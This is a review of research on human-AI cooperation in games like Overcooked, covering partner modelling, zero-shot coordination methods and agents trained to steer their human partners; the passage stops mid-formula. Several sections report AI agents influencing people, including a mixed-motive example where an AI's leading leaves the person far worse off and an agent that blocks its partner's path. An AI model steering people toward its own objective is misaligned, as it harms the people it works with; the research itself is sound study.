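# Human-AI cooperation when people adapt to the AI: the main settings and the case for multi-agent reinforcement learning

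## What it means for a person to adapt to an AI partner

Human-AI cooperation is the study of AI systems that share a task with a person. The system may be a robot that carries one end of a table, a car that merges in front of a human driver, or a program that plays the second cook in a video game. Researchers usually build such a system from records of how people have behaved, or from a simulated person based on those records. But people watch their partners and adapt to them. A person who takes over some of a slow robot's jobs may leave those jobs to a faster one. The records therefore show how people behaved with the partners they had at the time, and people may behave differently with a new AI partner.

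A very large number of people now use AI assistants to write, answer questions and act for them. With use, they learn how to phrase a request, what to check and what to delegate. A developer who fits a new assistant to last year's conversations is fitting it to habits that the assistant will change.

### Policies, rewards and best responses

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, human or machine. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. A *reward* is a number that scores each step. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to increase the total reward over the whole task. The program acts repeatedly, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. A trained policy can therefore accept a low reward now in order to get higher rewards later, which an AI has to do when it tries to lead its partner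 to change its behavior.

With two agents, the usual description of a shared task is the *cooperative Markov game*. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, write it as a tuple, that is, a list of its parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, H, \mathcal{R} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, meaning every situation the task can be in. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of joint actions, each containing one action per agent. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and joint action. $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the episode ends, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward, a single number that all the agents receive. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and joint action.

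*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks make onion soup. The state includes the cooks' positions, what they hold and what is in the pots. At each time step, each cook picks one of six actions: moving in one of four directions, waiting, or "interact", which picks up or puts down an item in front of the cook. A soup needs three onions and 20 time steps of cooking. Each delivery gives both players a reward of 20, and an episode in the experiments lasted 400 time steps.

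A *best response* is the policy that earns the most against a given partner policy. If $\pi_P$ is the person's policy and $\pi_{AI}$ the AI's, then

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_P) = \arg\max_{\pi_{AI}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s^h, a^h)\right]$$

where $r(s^h, a^h)$ is the reward at step $h$ and the expectation runs over the games that the two policies produce together. The partner's policy sits inside the definition. Nobody can say which policy is best for the AI without first saying how the person behaves, and there are three common ways to do so.

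### Three ways to model the person

The simplest approach is to treat the person as a fixed part of the environment. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen layout. They then used *behaviour cloning*, which trains a model to predict the actions people took in recorded play, to build a *human proxy*, a stand-in for a person during training or testing. They put this proxy in the game as part of the environment and trained an AI cook alongside it with ordinary single-agent RL.

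That step is mathematically sound as far as it goes. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows that once the partner's policy stays put, the AI faces a Markov decision process, which is the one-agent version of the game above. Its transition probabilities are those of the game, averaged over what the partner might do:

$$\mathcal{T}_{AI}(s' \mid s, a_{AI}) = \sum_{a_P} \pi_P(a_P \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a_{AI}, a_P)$$

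The best policy in this one-agent problem is a best response to $\pi_P$. The approach is still in use. For example, *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) tests its agents both with a cloned model as a fixed partner and with real people.

People differ, though, and a single clone does not distinguish between them. A richer approach gives each person a *hidden type*, which the robot cannot see. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, write the person's policy as $\pi^H(x_t; y)$, where $x_t$ is the state of the world and $y$ is the person's type. In their pilot studies, people could do a job in many different orders but kept to a few dominant ones, so a handful of types was enough. The robot starts with a probability for each type, revises the probabilities as it watches, and sometimes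 takes an action mainly to learn the person's type. Only the robot adapts in this model, because the person's type is fixed.

To let the person change too, Nikolaidis and colleagues add the history of past states and past robot actions, $h_t$, to the person's policy, which becomes $\pi^H(x_t, h_t; y)$. The same cook can now behave differently in two kitchens that look identical at this moment, because the robot behaved differently earlier.

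A *fixed partner* follows a policy that does not change in response to how the AI behaves, while an *adaptive partner* changes their policy in response to what the AI has done. A fixed partner may still react to what the AI is doing now. For example, a cook who steps aside whenever the robot stands in her way is following one unchanging rule. She is adaptive if, after the robot has blocked her ten times at one counter, she stops going there even when it is free.

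A complete history soon becomes too long to compute with, so Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that people remember only the most recent part of the interaction. In their model, the person uses this part to guess which plan the robot is following, then switches to that plan with a probability that depends on how willing the person is to adapt. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) instead summarizes the past in a hidden strategy $z$, which changes according to $P^z(z' \mid s, a, z)$, the probability of each next strategy given the state, the AI's action and the person's current strategy. In both models, the AI's action changes the state of the kitchen and may also change how the cook behaves. *Steering* means choosing actions partly for their effect on the person's behavior. *Mutual adaptation* means that the AI and the person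 each adjust to the other during the same interaction.

An AI that does well with fixed partners can do badly with adaptive ones. Biswas and colleagues used five existing methods for building adaptable agents to train agents in an Overcooked game with three possible recipes, using only fixed partners. The agents succeeded in about 95% of episodes with fixed partners, but in 35% to 56% of episodes with simulated partners that adapt, depending on the method.

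### A worked example with two choices

A much smaller game shows where such losses can come from. Two partners each choose A or B in every round, and both receive the same payoff:

| | Person plays A | Person plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays A** | 4 | 0 |
| **AI plays B** | 0 | 2 |

The person starts by playing B. She switches to A once she has seen the AI play A $k$ rounds in a row, and keeps playing A as long as the AI does. The game lasts $T$ rounds, where $T$ is at least $k$.

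If the AI always plays B, the pair matches on B every round and earns $2T$. If the AI always plays A, the pair mismatches and earns nothing in the first $k$ rounds, then earns 4 in each of the other $T-k$ rounds, for a total of $4(T-k)$. Always playing A is better when $4(T-k) > 2T$, or $T > 2k$. With $k=3$, always playing A earns 28 over ten rounds, while always playing B earns 20. Over six rounds both earn 12, and over five rounds always playing A earns 8, while always playing B earns 10.

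The AI's best response to this person is to lead from the first round or not at all, depending on the length of the game. Waiting $d$ rounds before starting to lead loses $2d$ points, because it replaces $d$ rounds on A, worth 4 points each, with $d$ rounds on B, worth 2 each. Giving up before the $k$th round is worse still, because the AI loses points on the mismatched rounds and the person never switches to A. A fixed partner who always plays B looks the same as this person in the first round, but the best response to that partner is B, however long the game is.

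Now suppose a developer has a large archive of past games in which the AI and the person always played B. A model cloned from the person's moves always predicts B, which is correct for every game in the archive. An AI trained against this clone learns that A earns 0 and B earns 2, so it settles on B and gets the best possible score when the developer tests it on the same clone. With the real person, it earns 20 points over ten rounds when it could have earned 28. Adding more games of this kind to the archive would not help, because none of them would contain three As in a row.

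The developer might drop the clone and let the AI experiment on the person directly, but this can fail too. If $k$ is 2 or more, a one-round trial of A earns nothing, and the AI would naturally conclude that A is worthless. A hundred such trials, each followed by a return to B, would also earn nothing and make that false conclusion look better supported. Random exploration, the standard remedy in RL, helps little here. An AI that plays A by chance in one round out of ten has a one in a thousand chance of playing it in any given three rounds in a row, and less than a one in a hundred chance of doing so anywhere in a ten-round game. Farias and Megiddo (2004), in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, call environments that respond to an agent's actions *reactive* and point out that exploring them takes more care than exploring those that don't.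 The trial has to last long enough for the person to respond, which also affects how long an evaluation should run.

A longer trial loses more points, however, and some people never switch. Suppose a share $p$ of people switch after three rounds and the rest always stay on B. In a ten-round game, the AI can play A for four rounds, since the fourth shows whether the person has switched, and then return to B if she has not. This earns 28 points with a person who switches and 12 with one who does not, while playing B throughout always earns 20. On average, the trial earns more only if $p$ is above one half. Nikolaidis and colleagues built a robot arm that faces a similar choice. The robot rates the right-hand of two bottles as the better one to fetch, but the user pushes the joystick to the left. The arm first moves straight ahead while it observes the user's inputs. If the user starts pushing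 right, the arm goes right, and if the user keeps pushing left, it goes left.

The published game closest to the A/B game is in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009). Each player has three actions, and they start on a joint choice worth 25, while the best one is worth 40. The teammate always plays the best reply to the leader's previous move. A leader who switches straight to the best action earns 0 for one round and 40 from then on. A leader who goes through the middle action first earns 10, then 33, then 40 from then on. Counting the opening round, this slower route falls 52 points short of a steady 40 per round, against 55 for the direct switch. By the fourth round it has also earned more than repeating the opening action would, 108 points to 100. If the teammate never adapts, repeating the opening action is best. Stone and colleagues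 assume a game long enough to recover the early losses, and note that in a shorter one the state would have to include the number of rounds left. Agmon and Stone (2012), in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, found that with several teammates the leader may be unable to reach the best joint action, and then does best by leading the team into a repeating cycle of choices.

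Models that treat people as fixed are still reasonable in some cases. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) acknowledges that people adapt over time, but deliberately covers only the first encounters, when a player arrives with a roughly fixed set of habits. In the five-round game, an AI that treated the person as fixed would have played the best response.

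### Conventions, shared payoffs and mixed motives

In the A/B game, matching on A and matching on B are both stable because neither partner gains by switching alone, even though the reward for B is half as large. Each is a *convention*, one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. If one plays A and the other plays B, they get no reward.

Adaptation does not guarantee that a pair will settle on a convention. Suppose the AI and the person are each trying to pick the same letter as the other. If they start on different letters and each copies the other's last move, they will swap letters every round and never match. Biswas and colleagues warn of this kind of oscillation when a robot adapts to a person as if the person's behavior were fixed. Training two AI agents together does not solve the problem either. This is a form of *multi-agent reinforcement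 learning* (MARL), in which two or more decision-makers act, and usually learn, in the same environment. Biswas and colleagues point out that such training often produces a single convention, which may differ from the one the person follows.

In the A/B game both partners receive the same reward, which makes it a *common-payoff game*. The opposite extreme is a zero-sum game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Carroll and colleagues use small decision trees to show why success in zero-sum games does not carry over to common-payoff games. In both trees, the AI wrongly expects the human to play perfectly. In the competitive tree, it expects 3 points and gets 7 because the human's mistake helps it. In the common-payoff tree, the mistake hurts both partners, and the AI gets 1 point instead of the 8 it expected.

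Many real situations lie between these extremes. In a *mixed-motive game*, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The A/B game becomes one if matching on A gives the AI 4 points and the person 1, while matching on B gives the AI 2 and the person 3. Both want to match, but they prefer different letters. If the person still gives way after three rounds, an AI that leads for ten rounds gets 28 points instead of 20, and the person gets 7 instead of 30. The AI makes the same moves as in the common-payoff version, where leading made both better off.

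It is not always clear which kind of game a designer has built. When Nikolaidis and colleagues let the robot guide the person, they give it a different reward function from the person's because the robot may know things the person does not. In the bottle example, the right-hand bottle might be heavier and so should go into the bin first. The person gains by following the robot if it is right about that, but gives up a better plan if it is wrong. Hong and colleagues warn of the same risk in their own method, since an AI that influences people under the wrong objective can leave them worse off.

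## Training a partner for the cooking game Overcooked

Overcooked has become the standard test of *zero-shot coordination*, cooperating well with a partner the AI never met in training. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) put the number of papers that use it this way at over 700 in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. The game runs fast on a computer, and its two cooks have to divide the jobs between them and move around a small grid where they can easily block each other.

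Most studies use some or all of the five kitchens that Carroll and colleagues designed:

- *Cramped Room* is a small shared space where the cooks easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook a shorter route to different jobs, so that one is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver soup.
- *Coordination Ring* is a narrow loop, and the cooks do best if they go round it in the same direction.
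- *Forced Coordination* separates the cooks so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
- *Counter Circuit* has a long counter in the middle. Passing onions across it is faster than carrying them round, but this is not obvious to a new player.

### Why a partner's mistake costs the AI

Many of the best game-playing programs learned through *self-play*, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. They beat human experts at Go and StarCraft although they had trained against other programs rather than people. Carroll and colleagues argue that self-play worked because these games were competitive, and they use two decision trees to illustrate this.

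An AI that plans for the worst case in a zero-sum game is guaranteed a minimum score, and its opponent's mistakes can only add to it, as when the expected 3 points became 7. In a common-payoff game, the AI plans for the best joint outcome, so a partner who departs from the plan can't raise the score and may lower it, as when 8 points became 1.

An AI that assumes its partner plays perfectly can also fail in Overcooked. Suppose one pot holds a finished soup and another still needs an onion. The person is closer to the onions and the AI is closer to the serving counter, so the best plan is for the person to add the onion while the AI fetches a plate. But the person is already going for a plate. The AI still expects the person to add the onion, so it fetches a plate too, and nobody brings the onion.

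Self-play also tends to get stuck on one way of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, explain that once the copies of an agent share a convention in a cooperative game, neither gains by switching alone. The agent then sees very little of what a different partner might do. In a competitive game, each copy keeps earning reward by exploiting the other, so their play keeps changing.

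### The 2019 experiment with a cloned cook

To measure the cost of ignoring real human behavior, Carroll and colleagues split their recordings of human pairs into two groups and trained a clone on each. After they discarded very poor games, they had between 12 and 17 recordings per kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long. For every recorded state $s$ and the action $a$ that the person took there, the cloning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that action more probable:

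$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

One clone was the AI's training partner, and the other was held out as the human proxy for testing. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other forever, so the researchers made stuck clones move at random. Most clones scored about as well as an average person in three kitchens, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

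The experiment compared the clone-trained agent with a self-play agent and an agent from *population-based training*, which trains a group of agents with each other and repeatedly replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. The self-play and population agents did extremely well when paired with copies of themselves, but struggled to match even a plain clone when paired with the human proxy. The clone-trained agent did far better with the proxy.

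Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher overall than the other two agents. It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the better of them in the remaining two. Carroll and colleagues attributed its weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the poor clones there.

Its lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. The paper suggests this was because people learned how the self-play agents behaved and worked around them. In Cramped Room, these agents kept trying to carry finished soup right and then down, even when the person stood in the way, and people learned to keep that route clear. In Coordination Ring, the agents kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. So part of the self-play agents' score with people probably came from the people's adjustments.

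The cloned cook could not make such adjustments, so an agent trained with it could not learn that a partner might. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they "modeled the human policy as stationary" and that real players learn as they go. They also mention another possible explanation for their main result. The clone was erratic, so training with it may have prepared the agent for a wider range of situations, whether or not it resembled a person. If so, other kinds of variety could have the same effect without human recordings.

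### Pools of simulated partners

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried exactly that. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP), begins with 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting weights. The researchers save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. Separate runs can settle on different conventions, and the saved versions range from novice to expert. This gives 96 partners. The researchers freeze them all and train a new agent to do as well as possible on average with a partner drawn from the pool:

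$$\max_{\pi_{AI}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_P \sim \text{pool}}\left[V(\pi_{AI}, \pi_P)\right]$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward when the two play together.

Removing the novices from the training pool, so that it held only fully trained partners, cut the agent's deliveries per game from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that moved at random. An agent trained only with experts gets no practice at covering for a partner who leaves jobs undone.

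Agents from different random starts can still play much alike, and several later methods push them apart. *Maximum-entropy population* training (MEP) pays the partners a bonus for unusual actions. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, use a bonus modelled on it:

$$r^{\text{div}} = -\log \bar{\pi}(a \mid o)$$

Here $\bar{\pi}(a \mid o)$ is the average probability that the population gives to action $a$ after observation $o$. An action with an average probability of 90% earns about 0.1, and one with 10% earns about 2.3.

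Hidden-utility Self-Play instead gives the simulated partners hidden reward functions, which *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* describes as modeling human biases. For example, a simulated cook might get extra reward for handling plates and so leave the onions to its partner. The AI has to work out this preference from the cook's behavior.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners by penalizing a partner for coming near a chosen game state, so it has to make the soup another way. As training goes on, the method picks fewer states that the task depends on, such as picking up a plate, because blocking those produces a useless partner. The AI trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself.

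### Generated and adversarial partners

A pool contains a limited number of cooks. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a model that can produce new ones. The method, GAMMA, starts from recorded games of people or simulated agents. An encoder network compresses each game into a short list of numbers, $z$, that captures the player's style, and a decoder network predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far. While these networks are being trained, the encoder's output is kept close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. The researchers can then draw a random $z$ from that distribution and give it to the decoder, which acts as a new partner, often with a style between those of the recorded players. The AI learning to cooperate trains with a different generated partner in each game.

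When only a few human recordings are available, Liang and colleagues encode them, find where they fall in the space of styles, and draw most partners from that region.

Random draws spend much of the training on partners the AI can already handle. An adversary could look for difficult ones instead, but the most difficult partner in a cooperative game is one that refuses to cooperate. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, deal with this in two ways. Their method, GOAT, keeps a GAMMA-style model frozen and lets the adversary choose only $z$. Since the model learned from cooperative games, it should have no sabotage to reproduce. They also have the adversary maximize *regret*:

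$$\text{regret} = V(\pi_z, \pi_z) - V(\pi_z, \pi_{AI})$$

Regret is the score a partner gets with a copy of itself, minus the score it gets with the AI. A partner that earns 200 with its copy and 60 with the AI has a regret of 140, so it is capable and the AI is failing to work with it. A partner that stands still earns nothing with its copy, so its regret cannot rise above zero. When Chaudhary and colleagues had the adversary minimize the team's score instead, one of the partners it chose stood still in a corner.

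### Training across many kitchens

All these methods vary the partner. Carroll and colleagues had suggested varying the kitchen, on the grounds that an agent trained on arbitrary layouts might need more general ways to coordinate. Jha and colleagues tested this idea with *Cross-Environment Cooperation* (CEC). It is plain self-play, but each game takes place in a new kitchen from a generator that can make about $10^{17}$ of them:

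$$\max_{\pi_{AI}} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \text{kitchens}}\left[V(\pi_{AI}, \pi_{AI}; m)\right]$$

Jha and colleagues use a tiny game to illustrate why training in new kitchens should help an agent work with new partners. In the game, two agents must enter different goal squares. Self-play on a single fixed map can produce one pair that learns "red goes up" and another that learns "red goes down", and agents from different pairs then fail together. If the goals and starting points move every game, a rule like that stops working, and the agent has to look at where its partner is going. CEC agents from separate runs scored 0.931 together on a map they had never seen, where a perfect responder would score 0.955.

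Agents trained on a single kitchen, including FCP agents, scored zero in 100 new kitchens. CEC agents could still cook in those kitchens with partners from other training runs.

But varied kitchens do not remove private conventions altogether. Zhang and colleagues looked at a group of CEC-style agents in one Counter Circuit situation and found that some preferred to move left with an onion while others turned to the pot. In a separate foraging game with new partners and new goal locations, CEC earned about half as much as their own method, *Cross-Environment Co-Play* (CECP). CECP joins the two kinds of variety. It trains several self-play agents across many kitchens, saves early, middle and late versions as in FCP, and freezes them. A new agent then trains with these partners, again across many kitchens:

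$$\max_{\pi_{AI}} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \text{kitchens},\; \pi_P \sim \text{pool}}\left[V(\pi_{AI}, \pi_P; m)\right]$$

Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two without much success. Zhang and colleagues added a second task, in which the agent predicts the next state of the kitchen. That state depends on what the partner is about to do, so predicting it pushes the agent to model its partner. Scores were clearly lower without this task.

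### Results with people in 2025 and 2026

Two studies from 2026 change what the agent learns from a pool of frozen partners. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* splits the agent into an upper policy that chooses among a few skills and a lower policy that turns the chosen skill into moves, and adds a bonus for making the skills distinct. Sheng and Paleja argue that varied partners alone are not enough when rewards are rare, so they reward the agent for moving the team's play towards the patterns of high-scoring simulated teams.

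| Study | People | Kitchens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring | CEC scored above FCP but below E3T, a self-play method with a partly random partner |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | Counter Circuit, Multi-Strategy Counter | No significant difference between GOAT and GAMMA in the first kitchen; GOAT 38% higher in the second |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | All five originals | State blocking scored highest in every kitchen |
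| Sheng and Paleja | 30 | Three, with one or two people per team | Significant gains in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size |
| *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* | 24 | All five originals | Higher average scores than HiPT, an earlier two-level agent, in every kitchen |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring | CECP scored significantly above five other methods, including FCP, MEP and CEC |

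These gains vary a lot between layouts. The two-level agent's lead over HiPT was 62 points in Asymmetric Advantages, or about three soups, but only 14 in Coordination Ring and 15 in Forced Coordination, each less than one soup. GOAT had more room to improve in Multi-Strategy Counter, perhaps because the cooks there can choose between onion and tomato soup. Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that both methods were already close to the best possible score in Counter Circuit.

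The table can't be used to rank the methods or to show that the newest is best, because the people and rival methods differ from one study to the next. Zhang and colleagues, for example, did not test CECP against GAMMA, GOAT, E3T or state blocking. Rankings also change when another group runs the same methods. In *cross-play*, which tests agents with partners from separate training runs, Jha and colleagues found CEC ahead of FCP on average over the original kitchens. Kang and colleagues found FCP ahead in three of the four kitchens they list, including Counter Circuit, where it scored 107 points to CEC's 52. They trained FCP for 30 million steps, whereas Jha and colleagues gave every method 3 billion, so the two groups were not testing equivalent agents.

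E3T, which had trained in the two test kitchens, scored higher with people than CEC, which had not. Yet people rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it collided with them least. An agent that follows people well is pleasant to work with, but it doesn't correct a bad plan. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC lost points because it went along with people even when their strategy was poor.

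Zhang and colleagues also provide some evidence that more partner variety isn't always better. They measured how much the members of each pool differed in their choice of action, where zero means identical behavior. CECP's pool scored 0.30, FCP's 0.31 and MEP's 0.34. The pool for CoMeDi, a method that trains partners to have incompatible conventions, scored 0.43. People did best with CECP's agent, even though its pool was the least varied. The range of kitchens and the prediction task may explain much of CECP's advantage.

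### Whether the AI needs human recordings

Strouse and colleagues concluded that it does not. In their tests with people, FCP scored significantly higher than an agent trained with a clone, and people preferred it. FCP also avoids the expense and privacy concerns of collecting recordings. In tests with their own participants, Liang and colleagues found instead that training on human data worked better than training on simulated populations, especially in the more complex Multi-Strategy Counter.

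The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Strouse and colleagues made their clones from five recordings per kitchen, about a third of what Carroll and colleagues had. Strouse and colleagues also compared training with one cloned cook to training with a pool of 96 partners, so FCP's advantage could have come from having varied partners rather than simulated ones. Liang and colleagues come closer to separating these two explanations, because GAMMA can build varied partners from either simulated or human data. It improved results with people in both cases, and human recordings still helped.

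GOAT later succeeded with a generative model trained only on simulated data from MEP agents. But Chaudhary and colleagues compared it with a GAMMA agent that had also learned from MEP agents, not with one that had learned from people. The evidence so far suggests that an AI can become a good partner in these small kitchens without human recordings, though a varied model of real people probably still helps when there are more ways to do the task. Even methods that train without human data usually use some for testing, because the human proxy is trained to imitate recorded players.

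Neither side's data shows how people adapt to the AI being trained, because the recordings are of people playing with other people. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues proposed fixing this by repeatedly collecting games between people and the current version of the agent and retraining the human model on them.

### Partners that do not respond to the agent

The clone-trained agent, FCP, MEP, the two-level agent, Sheng and Paleja's method and CECP all learn with frozen partners, which are fixed in the sense used above. Strouse and colleagues froze theirs so that the AI would have to adapt to its partner rather than wait for the partner to adapt.

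The other methods are harder to classify. GAMMA's decoder takes the game so far as input, so it could imitate a player who adjusts during a game, but only in ways that appear in its training recordings. GOAT's adversary responds to the AI between games by choosing harder partners, but each partner keeps one style for the whole game. CEC's partner learns, but it is a copy of the agent and so always has the agent's policy. State blocking mixes such copies with hampered partners that have trained only with each other.

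In the game with two choices, A and B, such a pool might contain some partners who always play A and others who always play B. An agent trained on it would learn to tell them apart quickly and match them, which is useful with a stranger. It would also learn to give in to every B player immediately, since none of them switches to A however long the agent holds out.

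## Agents that steer their human partner to a better strategy

To learn that holding out for A is worthwhile, an agent must train with partners who sometimes switch to A, or on records of people who did. The training must also count reward over a long enough period to include the gains after the switch.

### Learning how a partner's strategy changes

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to slow the driver behind it before roadworks. The first time they meet, the driver brakes when the car does. If the car seemed to brake for no reason, the driver goes round it the next time. A car that treats each meeting separately will not learn that its braking in one meeting affects what the driver does in the next.

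Their method, *Learning and Influencing Latent Intent* (LILI), represents the partner's way of playing as a hidden strategy $z$. It stays the same during one interaction and can change before the next:

$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i)$$

Here $z^i$ is the partner's strategy in interaction $i$, and $\tau^i$ is the agent's record of the states, actions and rewards in that interaction. The function $f$ gives the probability of each next strategy. Since the agent never observes $z$, an encoder network turns the record of the last interaction into eight numbers, and a decoder network uses them to predict the states and rewards of the next interaction. Those predictions are accurate only if the eight numbers encode what the partner is about to do.

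The agent's policy takes the predicted strategy as an input. RL then trains the policy to earn as much as possible over a long series of interactions:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} \gamma^i \, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, z^i)\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later interactions less weight. The formula does not directly reward the agent for influencing its partner. The agent learns to steer because some of the partner's strategies lead to more reward for the agent than others. In *opponent shaping*, a related technique, a learning program anticipates another program's training updates. Xie and colleagues also trained a version that predicts the partner's strategy but maximizes only the reward of the present interaction.

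In one simulation, the agent chases an invisible target that sits on a circle. The target moves one step clockwise if the agent ended the last round inside the circle, and one step counterclockwise if outside. The version without steering accurately reached the target wherever it went. LILI deliberately stopped short or overshot, which kept the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point.

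The researchers also had one robot arm block air hockey shots from another. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last blocked. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for a standard RL agent that did not model the striker's strategy. The blocker earned a bonus for blocks on the left, and LILI got the striker to shoot left 41% of the time. Against the version without steering, the striker shot evenly to the left, middle and right. The maximum for left shots was about half, since the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

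All these partners followed scripts. Xie and colleagues had planned a study with at least ten people, but the pandemic cut their time in the laboratory, and LILI proved too brittle in a pilot. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when people's shots were imperfect. The only version of LILI that played a recorded match against a person was the one without steering, which faced one expert. It blocked 29 of 40 shots, while the standard RL agent blocked 18.

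### Steering people with recorded human play

Human habits are hard to script, and trying out influence on people during training can be slow or unsafe. Hong and colleagues therefore trained agents on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, using *offline RL*, which learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings without further play. The recordings contain few examples of steering to copy, because people in Overcooked mostly take the next available job and rarely try to change what their partner does.

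Offline RL can get round this by joining pieces of different recordings. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and adjusts the estimate at every recorded step towards

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward at that step, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy would choose there. Suppose that in one recording a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter, and nothing comes of it. In another, a plate happens to lie near a player, who fills it with soup and delivers it ten steps later for 40 points. With $\gamma = 0.99$, having a plate near the partner is worth $40 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 36 points. Putting the plate down leads to a similar state one step later, so it is worth almost as much, although it earned nothing in its own recording. The agent can learn to leave a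 plate beside its partner even if no recorded player ever did so on purpose.

The same calculation can go badly wrong with actions that nobody took. If the estimate for such an action is too high, the agent will choose it, and there is no further play to correct the error. Hong and colleagues use *conservative Q-learning*, which adds a penalty during training:

$$\alpha\left(\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{data}})\right)$$

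The first term is large when any action has a high estimate, and the second subtracts the estimate for the action $a_{\text{data}}$ that the player took. Reducing the penalty therefore lowers the estimates of actions that the recordings do not support, with a strength set by $\alpha$. The method still works only if the recordings contain the right pieces, and the all-B archive in the A/B example has none.

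For their first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 ordinary games and five more in which one player earned a little extra for moving ingredients to counters, without the other player's knowledge. They then changed the agent's task so that a soup counted double in one kitchen if the human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. In the first kitchen, the agent put a plate on the counter near the person and went to fetch ingredients. The person dropped the onion they were carrying and plated the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that this maneuver appeared nowhere in the recordings.

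Leaving out a plate changes what the person does next, but not necessarily how they play afterwards. To make the influence last longer, Hong and colleagues added an encoder that estimates the person's current strategy $z$ from the last four game states. They trained it by having a second network predict the person's next action from $z$, and they penalized sudden jumps in the estimate. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, can then respond when the person changes strategy in the middle of a game, whereas LILI assumes that such changes don't happen.

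This time the recordings came from pairs in which one player knew that all-tomato soups counted double and the other knew only that some information was missing. When its partner headed for the onions, the trained agent blocked the way. Once the partner turned to the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work.

The same ten people tested the agents from both experiments, playing 30 games of 400 steps with each method in each kitchen. In the first experiment, offline RL scored higher than behaviour cloning and FCP. In the second, the agent with the strategy encoder beat an agent that saw only the current state, one that saw the recent history but had no separate estimate of strategy, and an offline version of LILI.

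An agent could also score higher by being a better cook. To check this, Hong and colleagues paired the agents from the second experiment with a scripted cook who always picked up onions, whatever the agent did. All the agents then earned roughly the same, which is good evidence that the gains with people came from changes in people's behavior. The researchers also point out that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence, because the kitchen starts with no soup cooking and earnings should rise with any competent partner. The experiments did not follow people into games with a different partner, where they might have gone back to onions.

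### Paying an agent to steer a team

Sheng and Paleja reward influence directly. They first train simulated teams with a bonus for actions that make a teammate's useful follow-up more likely:

$$r^{\text{inf}} = \max\left(q(y \mid o, a) - \omega(y \mid o),\, 0\right)$$

The event $y$ is that the teammate, within four steps, takes the action expected to change the kitchen most. The network $q$ predicts this event from the observation $o$ and the agent's action $a$, while $\omega$ predicts it from the observation alone. With several teammates, the bonus is the average over them. A simpler bonus for handing over items gave unstable results, and some agents passed items back and forth without making more soup.

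The final agent's bonus for moving play towards that of the high-scoring teams relies on $p_t(m)$, a network's estimate of how much the recent play $h_t$ resembles that of team $m$, and $S(m)$, that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1:

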